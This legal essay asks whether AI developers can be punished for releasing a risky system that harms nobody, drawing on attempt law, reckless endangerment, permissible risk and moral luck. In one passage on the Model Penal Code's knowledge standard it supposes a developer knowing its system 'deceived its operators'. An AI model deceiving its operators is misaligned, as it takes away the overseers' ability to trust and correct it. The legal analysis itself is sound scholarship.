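# Attempted and Completed Crimes as a Precedent for Punishing AI Risks That Never Materialized

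## How criminal law grades attempts, endangerment and completed harm

Criminal law punishes people for the harm they cause and for some harm they only tried to cause or made more likely. Shooting at someone and missing is a crime, and so is driving down a crowded street at a speed that could kill a pedestrian, even if nobody is hit. Legislatures usually set a lower penalty for such conduct than for the same conduct, done in the same state of mind, when it kills someone. This reduction is called the outcome discount. Some theorists defend it by arguing that causing harm makes a wrong worse. Others object that it rewards offenders for luck, an instance of what philosophers call moral luck.

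The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence (AI). A company that builds a powerful AI system may take a small risk of a very large disaster, which usually will not happen. If no disaster occurs, may the state still punish the company or the people who ran it, and how heavily? Attempts and crimes of endangerment are the closest precedents in criminal law, since neither requires that any harm occur. They support different penalties, because lawmakers treat failed attempts fairly severely and harmless recklessness lightly.

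### Crimes, attempts and states of mind

A crime is conduct for which the state may convict and punish a person, though legal systems differ on which offences count. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), an offence is a crime if a court may imprison the offender for it. An offence punishable only by a fine or another civil penalty is a "violation", which does not carry the legal disadvantages of a criminal record. The Institute is a private association of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Its Code, adopted in 1962, is a template for legislators and has no legal force of its own. By 1983, according to the Institute's director, Herbert Wechsler, thirty-four American states had enacted new criminal codes influenced by it. The Code's first stated purpose is to prevent conduct that "inflicts or threatens substantial harm", so its drafters assumed that the state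 may act against conduct that only threatens harm.

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code defines four such states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A contractor who pulls down a wall and kills a passer-by acts with purpose if he meant to kill. He acts with knowledge if he only wanted to clear the site but was practically certain that the wall would hit someone. He is reckless if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it would, and in doing so departed grossly from how a law-abiding person would have behaved. He is negligent if he failed to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it, and the lapse was gross. A prosecutor who needs to prove recklessness may do so by proving purpose or knowledge, but proof of recklessness does not establish either of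 those.

An attempt is conduct aimed at committing a crime that the offender does not complete. Gideon Yaffe observes in *Criminal Attempts* (2014) that attempts are crimes in every mature legal system, and he explains this by arguing that forbidding an act already forbids trying to do it. In his example, a father tells his daughter that she will get no ice cream if she jumps on the sofa. He catches her as she runs toward it, and she objects that he never told her not to *try*. She is right about what he said, but she still deserves to lose the ice cream.

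In most legal systems an attempt requires intention. California's definition, in Fresno State's extract from the *California Penal Code*, requires a specific intent to commit the crime and "a direct but ineffectual act" towards it. Under the Model Penal Code the prosecutor must generally prove purpose, though in some cases it is enough that the person believed their act would cause the forbidden result. The act need only be a "substantial step" towards the crime that strongly confirms the person's purpose, so conduct well before the crime itself, such as lying in wait for the victim or scouting out the place, can qualify.

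A complete attempt is one in which the offender did everything planned but still failed. *Punishment as Response to Harm* (Abdul Aziz, 2002) takes an illustration from Singapore's Penal Code. A man who buys poison and mixes it into food that he keeps has not yet attempted murder. He commits the attempt when he puts the food on his victim's table, after which nothing further depends on him. Complete attempts are the cleanest test of the outcome discount, because a poisoner whose victim does not eat the food has done exactly what a successful poisoner did. An offender whom the police stop before he finishes might still have turned back, which is a separate reason for leniency. Statutes seldom distinguish the two cases, so a lower maximum for "attempt" may combine a discount for the outcome with an allowance for not having finished.

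A person commits an endangerment offence by putting others in danger, even if nobody is harmed. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the offender wanted to hurt anyone, and recklessness is usually enough.

### How much failure takes off the penalty

American federal law punishes attempted killings much less severely than completed ones. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, first-degree murder carries death or life imprisonment and second-degree murder any term up to life, while the maximum for attempted murder is twenty years. For manslaughter in the heat of passion the maximum is fifteen years, and for attempted manslaughter seven. (These sections cover federal territory and ships at sea; most American homicides fall under state law.) Until November 1988 the maximum for attempted murder was three years. Congress then raised it to twenty in a single amendment, which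 does not look like the result of a settled theory of how much less to punish a failed crime.

Under section 664 of the California Penal Code, an attempt generally carries half the prison term of the completed crime, or half the maximum fine where the penalty is a fine. A life sentence cannot be halved, so the legislature made exceptions for the most serious crimes. Attempted murder with premeditation carries life with the possibility of parole. An attempt at any other crime with a maximum of life or death carries five, seven or nine years. For murder itself, section 190 sets a penalty of death, life without parole or twenty-five years to life in the first degree, and ordinarily fifteen years to life in the second. The penalty for attempting a planned killing is therefore only modestly lower than for completing it, a much smaller reduction than for an unplanned killing.

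Whether conduct counts as an attempt can greatly affect the sentence. Yaffe recounts the case of Ronald Decker, who paid $5,000 to have his sister murdered, but the man he took for a hired killer was an undercover police officer. In California, soliciting a murder carried at most nine years, while attempting one could bring a life sentence. The court held that Decker had attempted murder by making the down payment, though in Yaffe's view the judges failed to explain why.

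The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code removes most of the discount for attempts. Under section 5.05, an attempt has the same grade as the crime attempted, except that an attempt at a first-degree felony, the gravest class, is a second-degree felony. Murder is a first-degree felony, so the maximum sentence for attempting it is ten years rather than life. For less serious crimes, failure does not lower the grade. Trying to inflict serious bodily injury, for example, is aggravated assault whether or not the victim suffers any. According to the Code's notes, this made attempts more serious crimes than they were under the law at the time.

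The Model Penal Code's drafters supported equal grading because they thought "the proper focus of attention is the actor's disposition", as they wrote in a passage of their Commentary that the textbook section *Model Penal Code* reproduces. On this view, someone who has shown a firm disposition to kill is just as dangerous if the attempt fails. But if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the offender presents a real public danger, the Code requires the judge to reduce the grade and, in extreme cases, allows the judge to dismiss the case. Hawaii adopted equal grading in 1972. According to the commentary printed with the Hawaii State Legislature's *Grading of criminal attempt*, murder was then the only crime with a heavier sentence than its attempt.

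Germany and France use two other arrangements. Section 23 of the German Criminal Code allows but does not require judges to punish an attempt more leniently than the completed offence. For attempted murder, the judge can impose either life imprisonment, which is mandatory for the completed crime, or a term of three to fifteen years. French law prescribes no lower penalty for attempts. Article 121-4 of the French Penal Code counts a person who attempts a serious crime as its perpetrator, and attempted murder carries the same thirty-year maximum as murder. French judges can still sentence below the maximum, and may well give weight to the victim's survival.

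The harm caused by a failed attempt can affect its punishment. In Singapore, as Abdul Aziz described the law in 2002, murder carried the death penalty and attempted murder ten years in prison, but an attempt that hurt the victim could lead to life imprisonment. The same code punished attempting to obstruct a public servant the same as obstructing one. Abdul Aziz looked for a principle to explain why some attempts were punished the same as the completed offence and others were not, tried the distinction between offences against the state and offences against persons, and found that it did not hold.

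### Recklessness and the wider gap

The outcome matters much more when people take risks without meaning any harm. Section 211.2 of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code creates a general offence of reckless endangerment, which covers anyone whose reckless conduct puts or may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. It was meant to replace scattered older laws on particular hazards, such as reckless driving and the reckless use of guns. Recklessness and danger are presumed in the common case where a person knowingly points a firearm at someone, even if that person believed the gun was unloaded.

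Reckless endangerment is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. If the same conduct kills, it is manslaughter, and the maximum is ten years. If it kills and the offender showed extreme indifference to the value of human life, it is murder, and the maximum is life. With the same extreme indifference, the maximum is ten years if the victim is seriously injured and one year if the injury is minor or no one is hurt, so the penalty varies with the result alone. A negligent killing carries up to five years, but section 211.2 does not cover negligently endangering people without hurting them.

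The drafters' reason for punishing failed attempts severely seems to apply to endangerment too, but they did not treat endangerment the same way. A reckless person's disposition is no better when nobody happens to be in the way. Wanting to kill may reveal a worse disposition than not caring whether one kills, but that would justify lower penalties for all recklessness, not a tenfold difference between two people who were reckless in the same way.

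Not all states that enacted versions of the offence treat it as minor. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses nearly the same words as section 211.2 and makes the offence a second-degree misdemeanour. But under the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, a person who recklessly creates a grave risk of death, in circumstances that show depraved indifference to human life, commits a class D felony, with a maximum sentence of seven years. If the same conduct causes a death, it meets New York's definition of second-degree murder, and the maximum sentence is life.

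British road traffic law also sets punishment partly by outcome, and it is probably where most people encounter the problem. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, dangerous driving carries up to two years in prison. Causing death by dangerous driving carried up to fourteen years until 2022, when Parliament raised the maximum to life. Both offences use the same test for dangerous driving: the driving must fall far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and the danger must be obvious to such a driver. Two motorists can therefore take the same bend at the same speed and face different maximum sentences, life for the one who kills someone and two years for the one who does not.

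New Zealand's government once proposed to remove much of the legal difference between endangering people and killing them. Its Crimes Bill of 1989, which Abdul Aziz quotes, would have replaced much of the law of homicide with offences of "endangering". Anyone who acted with reckless disregard for the safety of others, knowing that serious bodily harm was likely, would have faced up to fourteen years in prison, whether or not anybody died. The maximum for negligent conduct likely to cause injury would have been two years. The Bill lapsed in 1993.

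The table puts the two kinds of case side by side.

| Law | Offender's state of mind | Penalty if someone dies | Penalty if nobody comes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | Intends to kill | Death or life (first degree); any term up to life (second degree) | Up to 20 years |
| California Penal Code | Intends to kill, with premeditation | Death, life without parole, or 25 years to life | Life with the possibility of parole |
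| California Penal Code | Intends to kill, without premeditation | Ordinarily 15 years to life | 5, 7 or 9 years |
| American Law Institute's Code | Intends to kill | Up to life, or death in states that keep it | Up to 10 years |
| German Criminal Code | Intends to kill (murder) | Life | Life, or 3 to 15 years if the court reduces it |
| French Penal Code | Intends to kill, without premeditation | Up to 30 years | Up to 30 years |
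| American Law Institute's Code | Reckless | Up to 10 years | Up to 1 year |
| American Law Institute's Code | Reckless, with extreme indifference to life | Up to life, or death in states that keep it | Up to 1 year |
| New York State | Reckless, with depraved indifference to life | Up to life | Up to 7 years |
| Road Traffic Act 1988 (Britain) | Drives dangerously | Up to life | Up to 2 years |

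These terms are mostly maximums, and judges often sentence well below them. The Model Penal Code's terms date from 1962, and the American Law Institute has since addressed sentencing in a separate work. The Code's terms are still useful here because one group of drafters graded every combination of state of mind and result on a single scale.

### Developers A and B

Suppose two developers, A and B, each build a powerful AI system and skip the same safety tests. The systems are equally dangerous. Each company's leaders believe there is a 1% chance that releasing their system will lead to mass death, and both companies release their systems. A's system kills thousands of people, and B's harms nobody.

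Neither developer wanted anyone to die, and a 1% chance is far below the practical certainty that knowledge requires, so recklessness fits best. Recklessness requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the Model Penal Code sets no percentage at which a risk qualifies. The Code requires a court to weigh the nature of the risk as well as its degree, so the court could count thousands of possible deaths against the low odds. If the court finds recklessness, those responsible at A have committed manslaughter, or murder if they showed extreme indifference to human life. Those responsible at B have committed reckless endangerment and face at most a year in prison, unless the legislature has enacted a special crime of risking a catastrophe.

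Whether the state may punish B is a separate question from whether it may punish B as severely as A. Someone who thinks that A's thousands of victims make A's wrong much worse can still want B convicted of something.

Punishment can also take different forms. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and carries public condemnation as well as a sentence. The defendants might be managers or the company itself, since a "person" under the American Law Institute's Code can include a corporation. A company cannot be imprisoned, and the Code's standard maximum fines are tiny for a large business, at $10,000 for the most serious felonies and $1,000 for a misdemeanour. A court may instead fine an offender up to double what it gained from the offence. That limit depends on gain rather than harm, so it would be the same for A and B if they made the same money from releasing early.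 The Code also allows a court to dissolve a company, but only if its board or a senior manager purposely engaged in a persistent course of criminal conduct, and a single reckless release would hardly meet that test.

A civil penalty is money that an offender pays to the state without being convicted of a crime. The standard of proof is usually lower than in a criminal case. The Code's closest equivalent is the violation, for which the prosecutor ordinarily need not prove any state of mind. If a statute required the safety tests, a regulator could therefore penalize A and B equally for skipping them, without proving what anyone at either company believed about the odds of harm.

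Punitive damages are money that a court awards in a private lawsuit to punish and deter the defendant, beyond what compensates the claimant. The claimant is normally someone the defendant has injured. A's victims and their families could ask for punitive damages, but B has injured nobody, so it is hard to see who would sue.

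## Why a risk-taking AI developer is not attempting a catastrophe

Developer B's leaders thought that releasing their system carried a 1% chance of mass death, and they released it hoping that nobody would die. They risked other people's lives, but they were not trying to kill anyone. If the system harms nobody, they get the outcome they wanted, whereas a gunman who misses his target has failed to do what he intended.

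Most attempt laws therefore do not cover B, so the fairly severe penalties for failed attempts do not apply to it. The Model Penal Code is slightly broader because it does not always require purpose. Its commentary describes a man who tries to demolish a building with a bomb, knowing that the people inside will die, but the bomb is defective. He is guilty of attempted murder although he had no wish to kill them. But he must believe that they will die, and B's leaders believed it was almost certain that nobody would.

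How well B's leaders understood their system's faults does not matter much. As Kenneth Simons points out in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), the Code has a stricter standard for knowing a result than for knowing a fact. A person knows a fact if it seems highly probable to them, but knows a result only if it seems practically certain. B's leaders could therefore know, in the Code's sense, that their system deceived its operators without knowing that it would kill.

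Intention is broader in much of continental Europe, where it includes *dolus eventualis*. Athina Sachoulidou's *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024) describes this as foreseeing that an act is likely to cause harm and going ahead regardless. A negligent person may also foresee the harm, but does not accept it and may have wished to avoid it. German courts can convict someone of an attempt on the basis of *dolus eventualis*, so B's leaders could be guilty of attempted homicide there if they had reconciled themselves to mass death. At odds of 99 to 1, they could plausibly reply that they had trusted it not to happen. Sachoulidou also reports that another scholar, Susanne Beck, doubts whether an abstract awareness that an AI system might do damage is enough for intention.

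### The dispute over attempted reckless homicide

Legislators could drop the requirement of intention and create a crime of attempted reckless homicide. It would cover a person whose reckless act kills no one but would have been manslaughter if it had. Colorado is the only American state whose courts have clearly recognized this crime.

*People v. Thomas*, a 1986 Colorado Supreme Court case, involved a conviction for attempting a crime of recklessness. A former girlfriend told John Thomas that a man living upstairs had raped her. Thomas went to the man's apartment with a pistol, posed as a policeman and brought him down to be identified. When the man fled, Thomas fired three shots and hit him twice. He testified that two were warning shots and the other was an accident. The jury could have convicted him of attempted murder, but instead convicted him of attempted reckless manslaughter and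 assault.

The court upheld the verdict on two grounds. First, Colorado's attempt statute requires only a substantial step towards the crime and the same state of mind as the completed crime, so Thomas had to intend the risky act but not anyone's death. Second, the judges reasoned that a person who consciously runs an unjustified risk of killing is hardly less dangerous to society than one who chooses to kill. The Model Penal Code's drafters had reasoned similarly about failed attempts.

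*Thomas* is a weak precedent for convicting B, because Thomas shot a man twice. Justice Dubofsky joined the decision only because she thought he had come close enough to intending harm. She worried that the new crime could cover someone who speeds round a bend on the wrong side of the road when nothing is coming the other way.

Courts in nearly every other state that has considered the question have refused to recognize the crime. Hawaii's Supreme Court refused in 1995, saying it could find no jurisdiction that took the other view, though it seems to have overlooked Colorado. Because Hawaii graded attempts the same as completed crimes, recognizing the crime could have exposed a reckless person who killed nobody to the same maximum sentence as one who killed.

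Michael Cahill, in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law* (2007), argues that the usual objections to attempt liability for recklessness either fail or would count equally against any general law of attempts. One objection is that to attempt something is to try to do it, and nobody tries to bring about a result that they merely risk. Cahill replies that legislators could give the crime another name. He also thinks the current rule is hard to defend on its merits. A person who recklessly creates a 20% chance of death is guilty of homicide if the victim dies, while someone who creates a 75% chance and kills nobody is not guilty even of attempted homicide, although his conduct was more dangerous.

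The philosopher Antony Duff has tried to keep the ordinary meaning of "attempt" while allowing some reckless attempts. On his test, a person attempts a crime if carrying out their intention would necessarily amount to committing it. Cahill discusses two of Duff's examples. In the first, a hunter shoots at what is probably a deer but may be a person. If it is a person and he misses, Duff would convict him of attempted manslaughter, because he was trying to kill whatever he was shooting at. In the second, a man dynamites a building without taking adequate steps to protect the people living nearby. Duff would acquit him of attempt, even if he created a greater risk of death than the hunter did, because he could do everything he intended without killing anyone.

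B is like the man with the dynamite. Cahill does not share Duff's intuition that the two men differ morally, and he suspects that both sets of victims would ask, "Are you trying to kill me or something?" But even Duff's broader definition of attempt does not cover B.

Other critics fear that the crime would have no limits, and that a drunk person might be guilty as soon as they put the key in the ignition. Cahill answers that every unfinished attempt raises this problem, since it is just as hard to say when a man driving to a murder has begun to attempt it. He found sixteen Colorado appellate cases involving convictions for attempted reckless manslaughter or the more serious crime of attempted extreme-indifference murder. Ten were shootings and four were stabbings, and in all sixteen the defendant had finished the dangerous act.

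Another objection concerns felony murder, the rule in most states that a death caused during a serious crime can be murder even if it was accidental. The objection is that if reckless attempts are possible, courts will also have to accept attempted felony murder, and every armed robber will be guilty of it. Cahill thinks this is a reason to abolish felony murder. Legislators could also avoid the problem without abolishing the rule, by making recklessness the minimum mental state for an attempt.

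Colorado police arrested Isidore Griego twice for drunk driving, once after he swerved across the centre line and once when they found him asleep at the wheel with the engine running. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to kill "any and all members of the public in his vicinity". A jury convicted him of attempted manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to four years. In *People v. Griego* (2018), a majority of the Colorado Supreme Court ordered an acquittal. It held that the defendant must have endangered an "actual, discernible person", and that otherwise prosecutors could turn almost any bad driving into a felony. Justice Coats objected in dissent that whether another driver comes within range is a matter of chance and has no bearing on what the drunk driver knew or chose.

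After *Griego*, even Colorado's law might not cover B. A prosecutor could argue that an AI system capable of causing mass death endangers everyone, so discernible victims are easy to find. B's lawyers would answer that the system never came close to harming any of them, which raises the question of whether it posed a real risk.

Cahill finds the dispute over attempts odd because hardly anyone objects to punishing the same conduct as reckless endangerment. Twenty-four states had a general endangerment offence when he wrote, and its boundaries are as uncertain as those of attempt. Courts have not settled how many crimes a person commits by endangering a crowd. A New York court held that it is one crime however many people are in danger, while Pennsylvania prosecutors charged a driver who fell asleep with twenty-three counts, one for each person in his van. For a developer that endangered thousands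 of people, the number of counts could matter more than the maximum penalty for each.

Whether reckless conduct is labeled an attempt or endangerment also affects the sentence. Cahill found twenty-one states that criminalize both reckless homicide and reckless endangerment. In twelve of them, attempted reckless homicide would be at least two grades more serious than endangerment.

### Two reductions, only one of them for luck

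Under the Model Penal Code, a person who kills on purpose faces up to life in prison, while B's leaders face at most one year. If their recklessness had killed people, as happened at A, the maximum would have been ten years. The drop from life to ten years is therefore for lacking the intention to kill, and the drop from ten years to one is the outcome discount, since A and B differ only in the result.

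Comparing B with a failed assassin, who faces up to ten years, therefore does not measure B's luck. Neither has hurt anyone, so their sentences differ only because their intentions do. Someone who objects only to rewarding luck has no reason to object to that difference. Abolishing the outcome discount would raise B's maximum to A's ten years, but not to life.

If the leaders showed extreme indifference to human life, A's maximum would rise to life in prison and B's would stay at one year, so the whole reduction would be an outcome discount. Cahill points out that this result is inconsistent, because legislators treat the worst recklessness as morally equivalent to intention when somebody dies, but most of them don't when nobody dies.

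In Colorado, how much the sentence falls when nobody dies depends on the charge. Manslaughter ordinarily carries two to six years, according to the Colorado Legal Defense Group, a law firm. Cahill reports that in 2006 attempted manslaughter carried one to three years and reckless endangerment up to six months. Without a death, the maximum would therefore be half that for manslaughter if the attempt charge succeeded, or a twelfth if the prosecutor could prove only endangerment.

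### Was developer B reckless?

B's recklessness has so far been assumed, but a prosecutor would have to prove that B's leaders were aware of the risk, that it was substantial, and that nothing justified taking it. The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000) goes through these elements in detail. Nathan Hall, a ski-lift operator and former racer, skied straight down a steep, bumpy slope at Vail, lost control, and hit and killed another skier. The lower courts dismissed the manslaughter charge, one of them because Hall's skiing was not more likely than not to kill someone, but the Supreme Court sent him to trial.

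Hall was reckless only if he was actually aware of the risk, but the court held that a jury could infer this from his experience and training, which included instruction in skiing safely. The people who run AI companies are experts too. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an interview that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10% to 25%.

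Such statements would help a prosecutor, but probably not enough. They are about the future of a whole technology, and a chief executive can believe them while thinking that this year's model is safe. A guide from the Australian Attorney-General's Department warns that the obviousness or notoriety of a risk is at best evidence of recklessness. In its example, a motorist who causes an explosion by lighting a cigarette while filling his car with petrol has very likely not been reckless, because the danger probably never crossed his mind. An internal memo containing an estimate of a 1% chance of disaster from this release would be much stronger evidence than any interview.

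A company that carefully estimates the danger creates evidence against itself, while one that never does so may be merely negligent, and the Model Penal Code has no general offence of negligent endangerment. Leaders might also be wrong to think their system is dangerous. Findlay Stark, a criminal law scholar at Cambridge, argues that a person is normally reckless only if it was reasonable to believe that the conduct put others at risk. On his view, leaders with no good grounds for their fears would usually escape conviction, whatever risk estimate they had announced.

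Whether 1% is "substantial" depends on how grave the possible harm is. In *Hall* the court said that a risk can be substantial at well below 50% if the harm is grave enough. Its example was pointing a revolver with one loaded chamber at someone's head and pulling the trigger, which kills at most one time in six. Cahill suggests that even a 10% chance of death might be enough. B's 1% is lower than either figure, but many more people would die. If the disaster would kill 5,000 people, a 1% chance of it amounts to 50 expected deaths, 300 times as many as the revolver's one-sixth.

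No rule obliges a court to do that multiplication. The judges in *Hall* were comparing death with minor injury when they discussed the magnitude of harm, and they did not have to decide whether many possible deaths can make up for low odds. Still, it would be strange to call a one-in-six chance of killing one person substantial and a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing thousands trivial. Some theorists would not ask whether a risk is substantial. In *Retributivism Refined*, Simons discusses a theory on which any unjustified risk, however tiny, would be criminal.

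Justification is B's best defence. The court in *Hall* gives the example of a surgeon who is not reckless in performing an operation with a 75% chance of killing the patient if the patient will certainly die without it. B's leaders could argue that their system would speed up medical research and save more lives than it put at risk. But the patient the surgeon endangers also stands to gain from the operation, while most of the people B endangered had no say and might gain little.

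B also had a safer way to get most of the same benefits. *Hall* requires a court to look at the specific conduct that created the danger, such as driving a truck with failing brakes rather than just driving a truck. For B, that conduct is releasing the system without the tests. Suppose the tests would have taken two months and cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%. The benefit of having the system two months sooner, not everything AI may ever do for medicine, must then justify the extra 0.8 percentage points of risk. B might add that a less careful rival would have used those two months to get ahead. A jury could take that argument seriously, though any company in a race could make it.

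American prosecutors have found it hard to convict the makers of dangerous technology, even when people have died. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on generative AI, recounts how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. The prosecutors argued that executives had known of the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but found no basis for charging the company. California prosecutors did convict Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour after about thirty earlier incidents in which they had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs. A prosecutor charging B would have no victim and perhaps no earlier incidents to cite.

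### Whether American law already forbids it

People who fear that AI could kill everyone, most of whom say they are not lawyers, have asked in online forums whether building it is already a crime. They are right that many states punish reckless endangerment and that this crime requires no intent to hurt anyone, but several of their other arguments are mistaken.

American endangerment statutes do not require that conduct resemble something that has already killed people, and the Model Penal Code's drafters wrote theirs so that legislators would not have to list hazards one by one. A prosecutor would therefore not have to liken AI to a car chase, a badly built bridge or a dangerous pet. Such comparisons might help persuade a jury that the danger was real, but they are not an element of the crime. The crime also does not require a particular degree of expert consensus, which is only evidence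 of how large the risk was and of what the defendants knew.

Those who look for a federal crime are mostly looking in the wrong place. Cahill's list of general endangerment offences contains only state laws. The federal definition of domestic terrorism covers only acts that already break some criminal law and that appear intended to intimidate or coerce. One suggestion is that it could apply to developers of a sufficiently powerful AI because they might end up stronger than governments, but a developer can foresee becoming powerful without intending to coerce anybody. Treating that foresight as intent repeats the mistake of treating B's gamble as an attempt.

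### Permissible risk and new endangerment offences

Continental lawyers often use the doctrine of permissible risk to decide whether a risk is justified. Driving and nuclear power are dangerous even when people are careful, but the law allows them because they benefit society, and it requires precautions. Sachoulidou explains that the doctrine limits the duty of care, so if people take all the required precautions and someone is hurt anyway, nobody is criminally liable. The law permits the activity only as long as there is good reason to trust the precautions.

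Whether a risk was permissible does not depend on its result. If A and B had both taken every required precaution, A's leaders would have committed no crime even though thousands died. If the law required the tests that both companies skipped, neither could rely on the doctrine, but that would not by itself make B guilty of a crime. Crimes of negligence usually require a harmful result, so A could be charged with negligent killing, while B could not be charged unless an endangerment offence applied.

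Sachoulidou doubts that legislators can yet say how much risk from AI is permissible. They set acceptable levels of danger for cars after cars had become familiar, but AI systems and their risks are still new and change quickly. Few established standards of care exist for judging a developer's conduct. The European Union's AI Act should produce more, but she notes the concern that companies helping to write them may try to keep their own costs down. The doctrine may also leave victims to bear some injuries without redress.

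Sachoulidou instead considers a new endangerment offence, such as releasing an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the release caused any harm, so A and B would be equally guilty. Her main concern, though, is that when an AI system does hurt someone, it may be impossible to trace the injury to one person's mistake or to show that anyone could have foreseen it. That concern applies less to B's leaders, who had foreseen mass death and quantified the risk.

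Sachoulidou calls both solutions imperfect. A new offence might discourage developers from building systems that learn, although AI is useful largely because it learns, and it could extend criminal law to matters that ordinary regulation should handle. It is also unclear who would enact the offence. Most EU member states do not produce AI systems and may lack the expertise to define the crime, and the EU has limited power to require criminal penalties. She still favours legislating over waiting, because inaction would leave victims without the protection of criminal law. She does not say how severe the penalty should be, or whether it should rise if people die.

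## The argument that the discount rewards luck

A new offence that covered both A and B would leave open whether a court should punish A more heavily because people died. Many criminal law theorists think it should not. They regard the outcome discount as a reward for luck, and their case usually takes this form:

1. People deserve punishment only for what they control.
2. Once they have acted, the result is outside their control.
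3. So the result should not change their punishment.

A critic can reject the first premise by denying either that people are blameworthy only for what they control or that punishment should be proportional to blame.

Sanford Kadish (1994), in *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw*, illustrates the argument with a father who stabbed his son in anger and pleaded guilty to aggravated battery, which Kadish treats as attempted murder for simplicity. The father served several months of a two-year sentence and was paroled. The son remained in hospital and died three months after his father's release, and the prosecutor then charged the father with murder. Kadish asks what the father did in prison or on parole to deserve more punishment. The father did nothing, and his son's death did not make him more dangerous.

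Joel Feinberg describes a purer case in *Equal Punishment for Failed Attempts* (1995). Two men hate their enemies for the same reasons, form the same intention to kill and take careful aim. One kills his enemy, but the other misses because a mosquito lands on his nose as he starts to pull the trigger. Feinberg argues that the second man deserves no credit for the mosquito, so giving him a lighter sentence is arbitrary.

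Both examples involve violence against a chosen victim, but Kadish also gives one closer to an AI developer's gamble. Malone and his friend took turns spinning the cylinder of a revolver loaded with one round, aiming at each other and pulling the trigger. On Malone's turn the gun went off and killed his friend, and a Pennsylvania court convicted him of second-degree murder. If the bullet had been in another chamber, he would have committed at most a minor offence, and before legislators created general endangerment offences he might have committed none.

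Stephen Schulhofer, in *Harm and Punishment* (1974), puts the burden of proof on defenders of the discount, because none of the usual aims of punishment seems to depend on the result. He reasons that either murder is punished too harshly or attempted murder too leniently. He suggests that the emphasis on results survives from a time when punishment was official vengeance and the penalty for maiming someone was to suffer the same injury. He concedes that a legislature could defend the discount if it still wanted retaliation for its own sake, but most American states disavow that aim.

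Schulhofer also points out that under the Model Penal Code the result can count for more than the offender's state of mind. Negligent killing carries a higher maximum penalty than reckless endangerment, so a person who kills without noticing the danger can be punished more heavily than one who saw the danger and went ahead but killed no one.

Some writers defend the discount specifically for people who take risks. They say that someone who risks other people's lives should be punished if harm follows, but that it would be unfair to punish him as severely if it doesn't. B's leaders would find this appealing. Schulhofer replies that when legislators make it a crime to take a risk, they have already decided that nobody may take it. The offender is at fault for taking the forbidden risk, and he cannot demand a lower penalty because no harm followed.

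### What the offender still controls

The second premise is not always true. Schulhofer imagines two husbands who each shoot their wife in the same part of the brain, intending to kill. One repents at once, calls a hospital and has the country's best neurosurgeon flown in, but his wife dies. The other tries to stop anyone from finding his wife, but the neighbours have heard the shot, and she recovers. Schulhofer uses the case to challenge the intuition that the one who kills is always more culpable. The case also illustrates that people can often influence the result after they have acted.

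AI developers may have much more of this kind of control than a gunman. They can monitor a system after releasing it, restrict what it does or withdraw it. Suppose A ignored a month of warnings before its system killed people, while B withdrew its system at the first one. B would then deserve some credit for the difference in results, and equal punishment would not follow from the control argument. The argument applies to A and B only if they behaved alike both before and after the release.

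A's leaders could have prevented the deaths by not releasing the system, so in that sense they did control them. This is consistent with the control argument, because B's leaders could also have ruled out a disaster by not releasing theirs, and neither company controlled which of them would be unlucky.

### Luck in character and circumstance

Philosophers discuss the first premise under the name of moral luck, a phrase that Bernard Williams introduced expecting it to sound like a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) says that moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though a significant part of what we judge them for depends on factors beyond their control. In 1979 Thomas Nagel distinguished four kinds:

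- Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out. It is the same as outcome luck, and it is the only kind that separates A from B.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Nagel's example is a Nazi collaborator who might have led an exemplary life if his employer had moved him to Argentina in 1929.
- Constitutive luck is luck in one's character, such as being cowardly or selfish.
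- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does. Nagel regarded it as essentially the problem of free will.

If a lack of control always cancels blame, it does so for all four kinds of luck, which is a problem for the control argument. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that helped to make them reckless. It is also luck when a reckless person never gets the chance to run an AI company and so endangers nobody with an AI system. Nagel concluded that when we apply the principle strictly, the area of legitimate moral judgment shrinks "to an extensionless point". A principle that ruled out blaming anyone would not help people who want to punish A and B alike.

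Kadish replies that luck before a choice differs from luck after it. The collaborator might never have shown his faults had he lived in Argentina, but he did make the choice for which we blame him, and nobody forced him to. Kadish quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who argues that two people who would both give in to temptation act differently if only one of them meets it, whereas hitting or missing a target makes no difference to how a shooter acted. Kadish adds that luck in character and causes threatens responsibility only if determinism is true, which is open to dispute and which the criminal law rejects. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009), in *Only Culpability, Not Resulting Harm, Affects Desert*, likewise claim that luck in character and opportunity leaves criminal responsibility intact, while luck in results is irrelevant to it.

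These replies are reasonable, but they change the argument's first premise. Nobody fully controls the temptations they meet, so the premise has to narrow from the claim that people deserve punishment only for what they control to the claim that they deserve it only for what they choose. The narrower claim is plausible, but people who think causing harm matters in itself will not accept it, and the argument can no longer rely on a general principle about luck to show that they must. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who defends the discount, argues that if luck in our choices does not cancel blame, luck in their results need not cancel it either.

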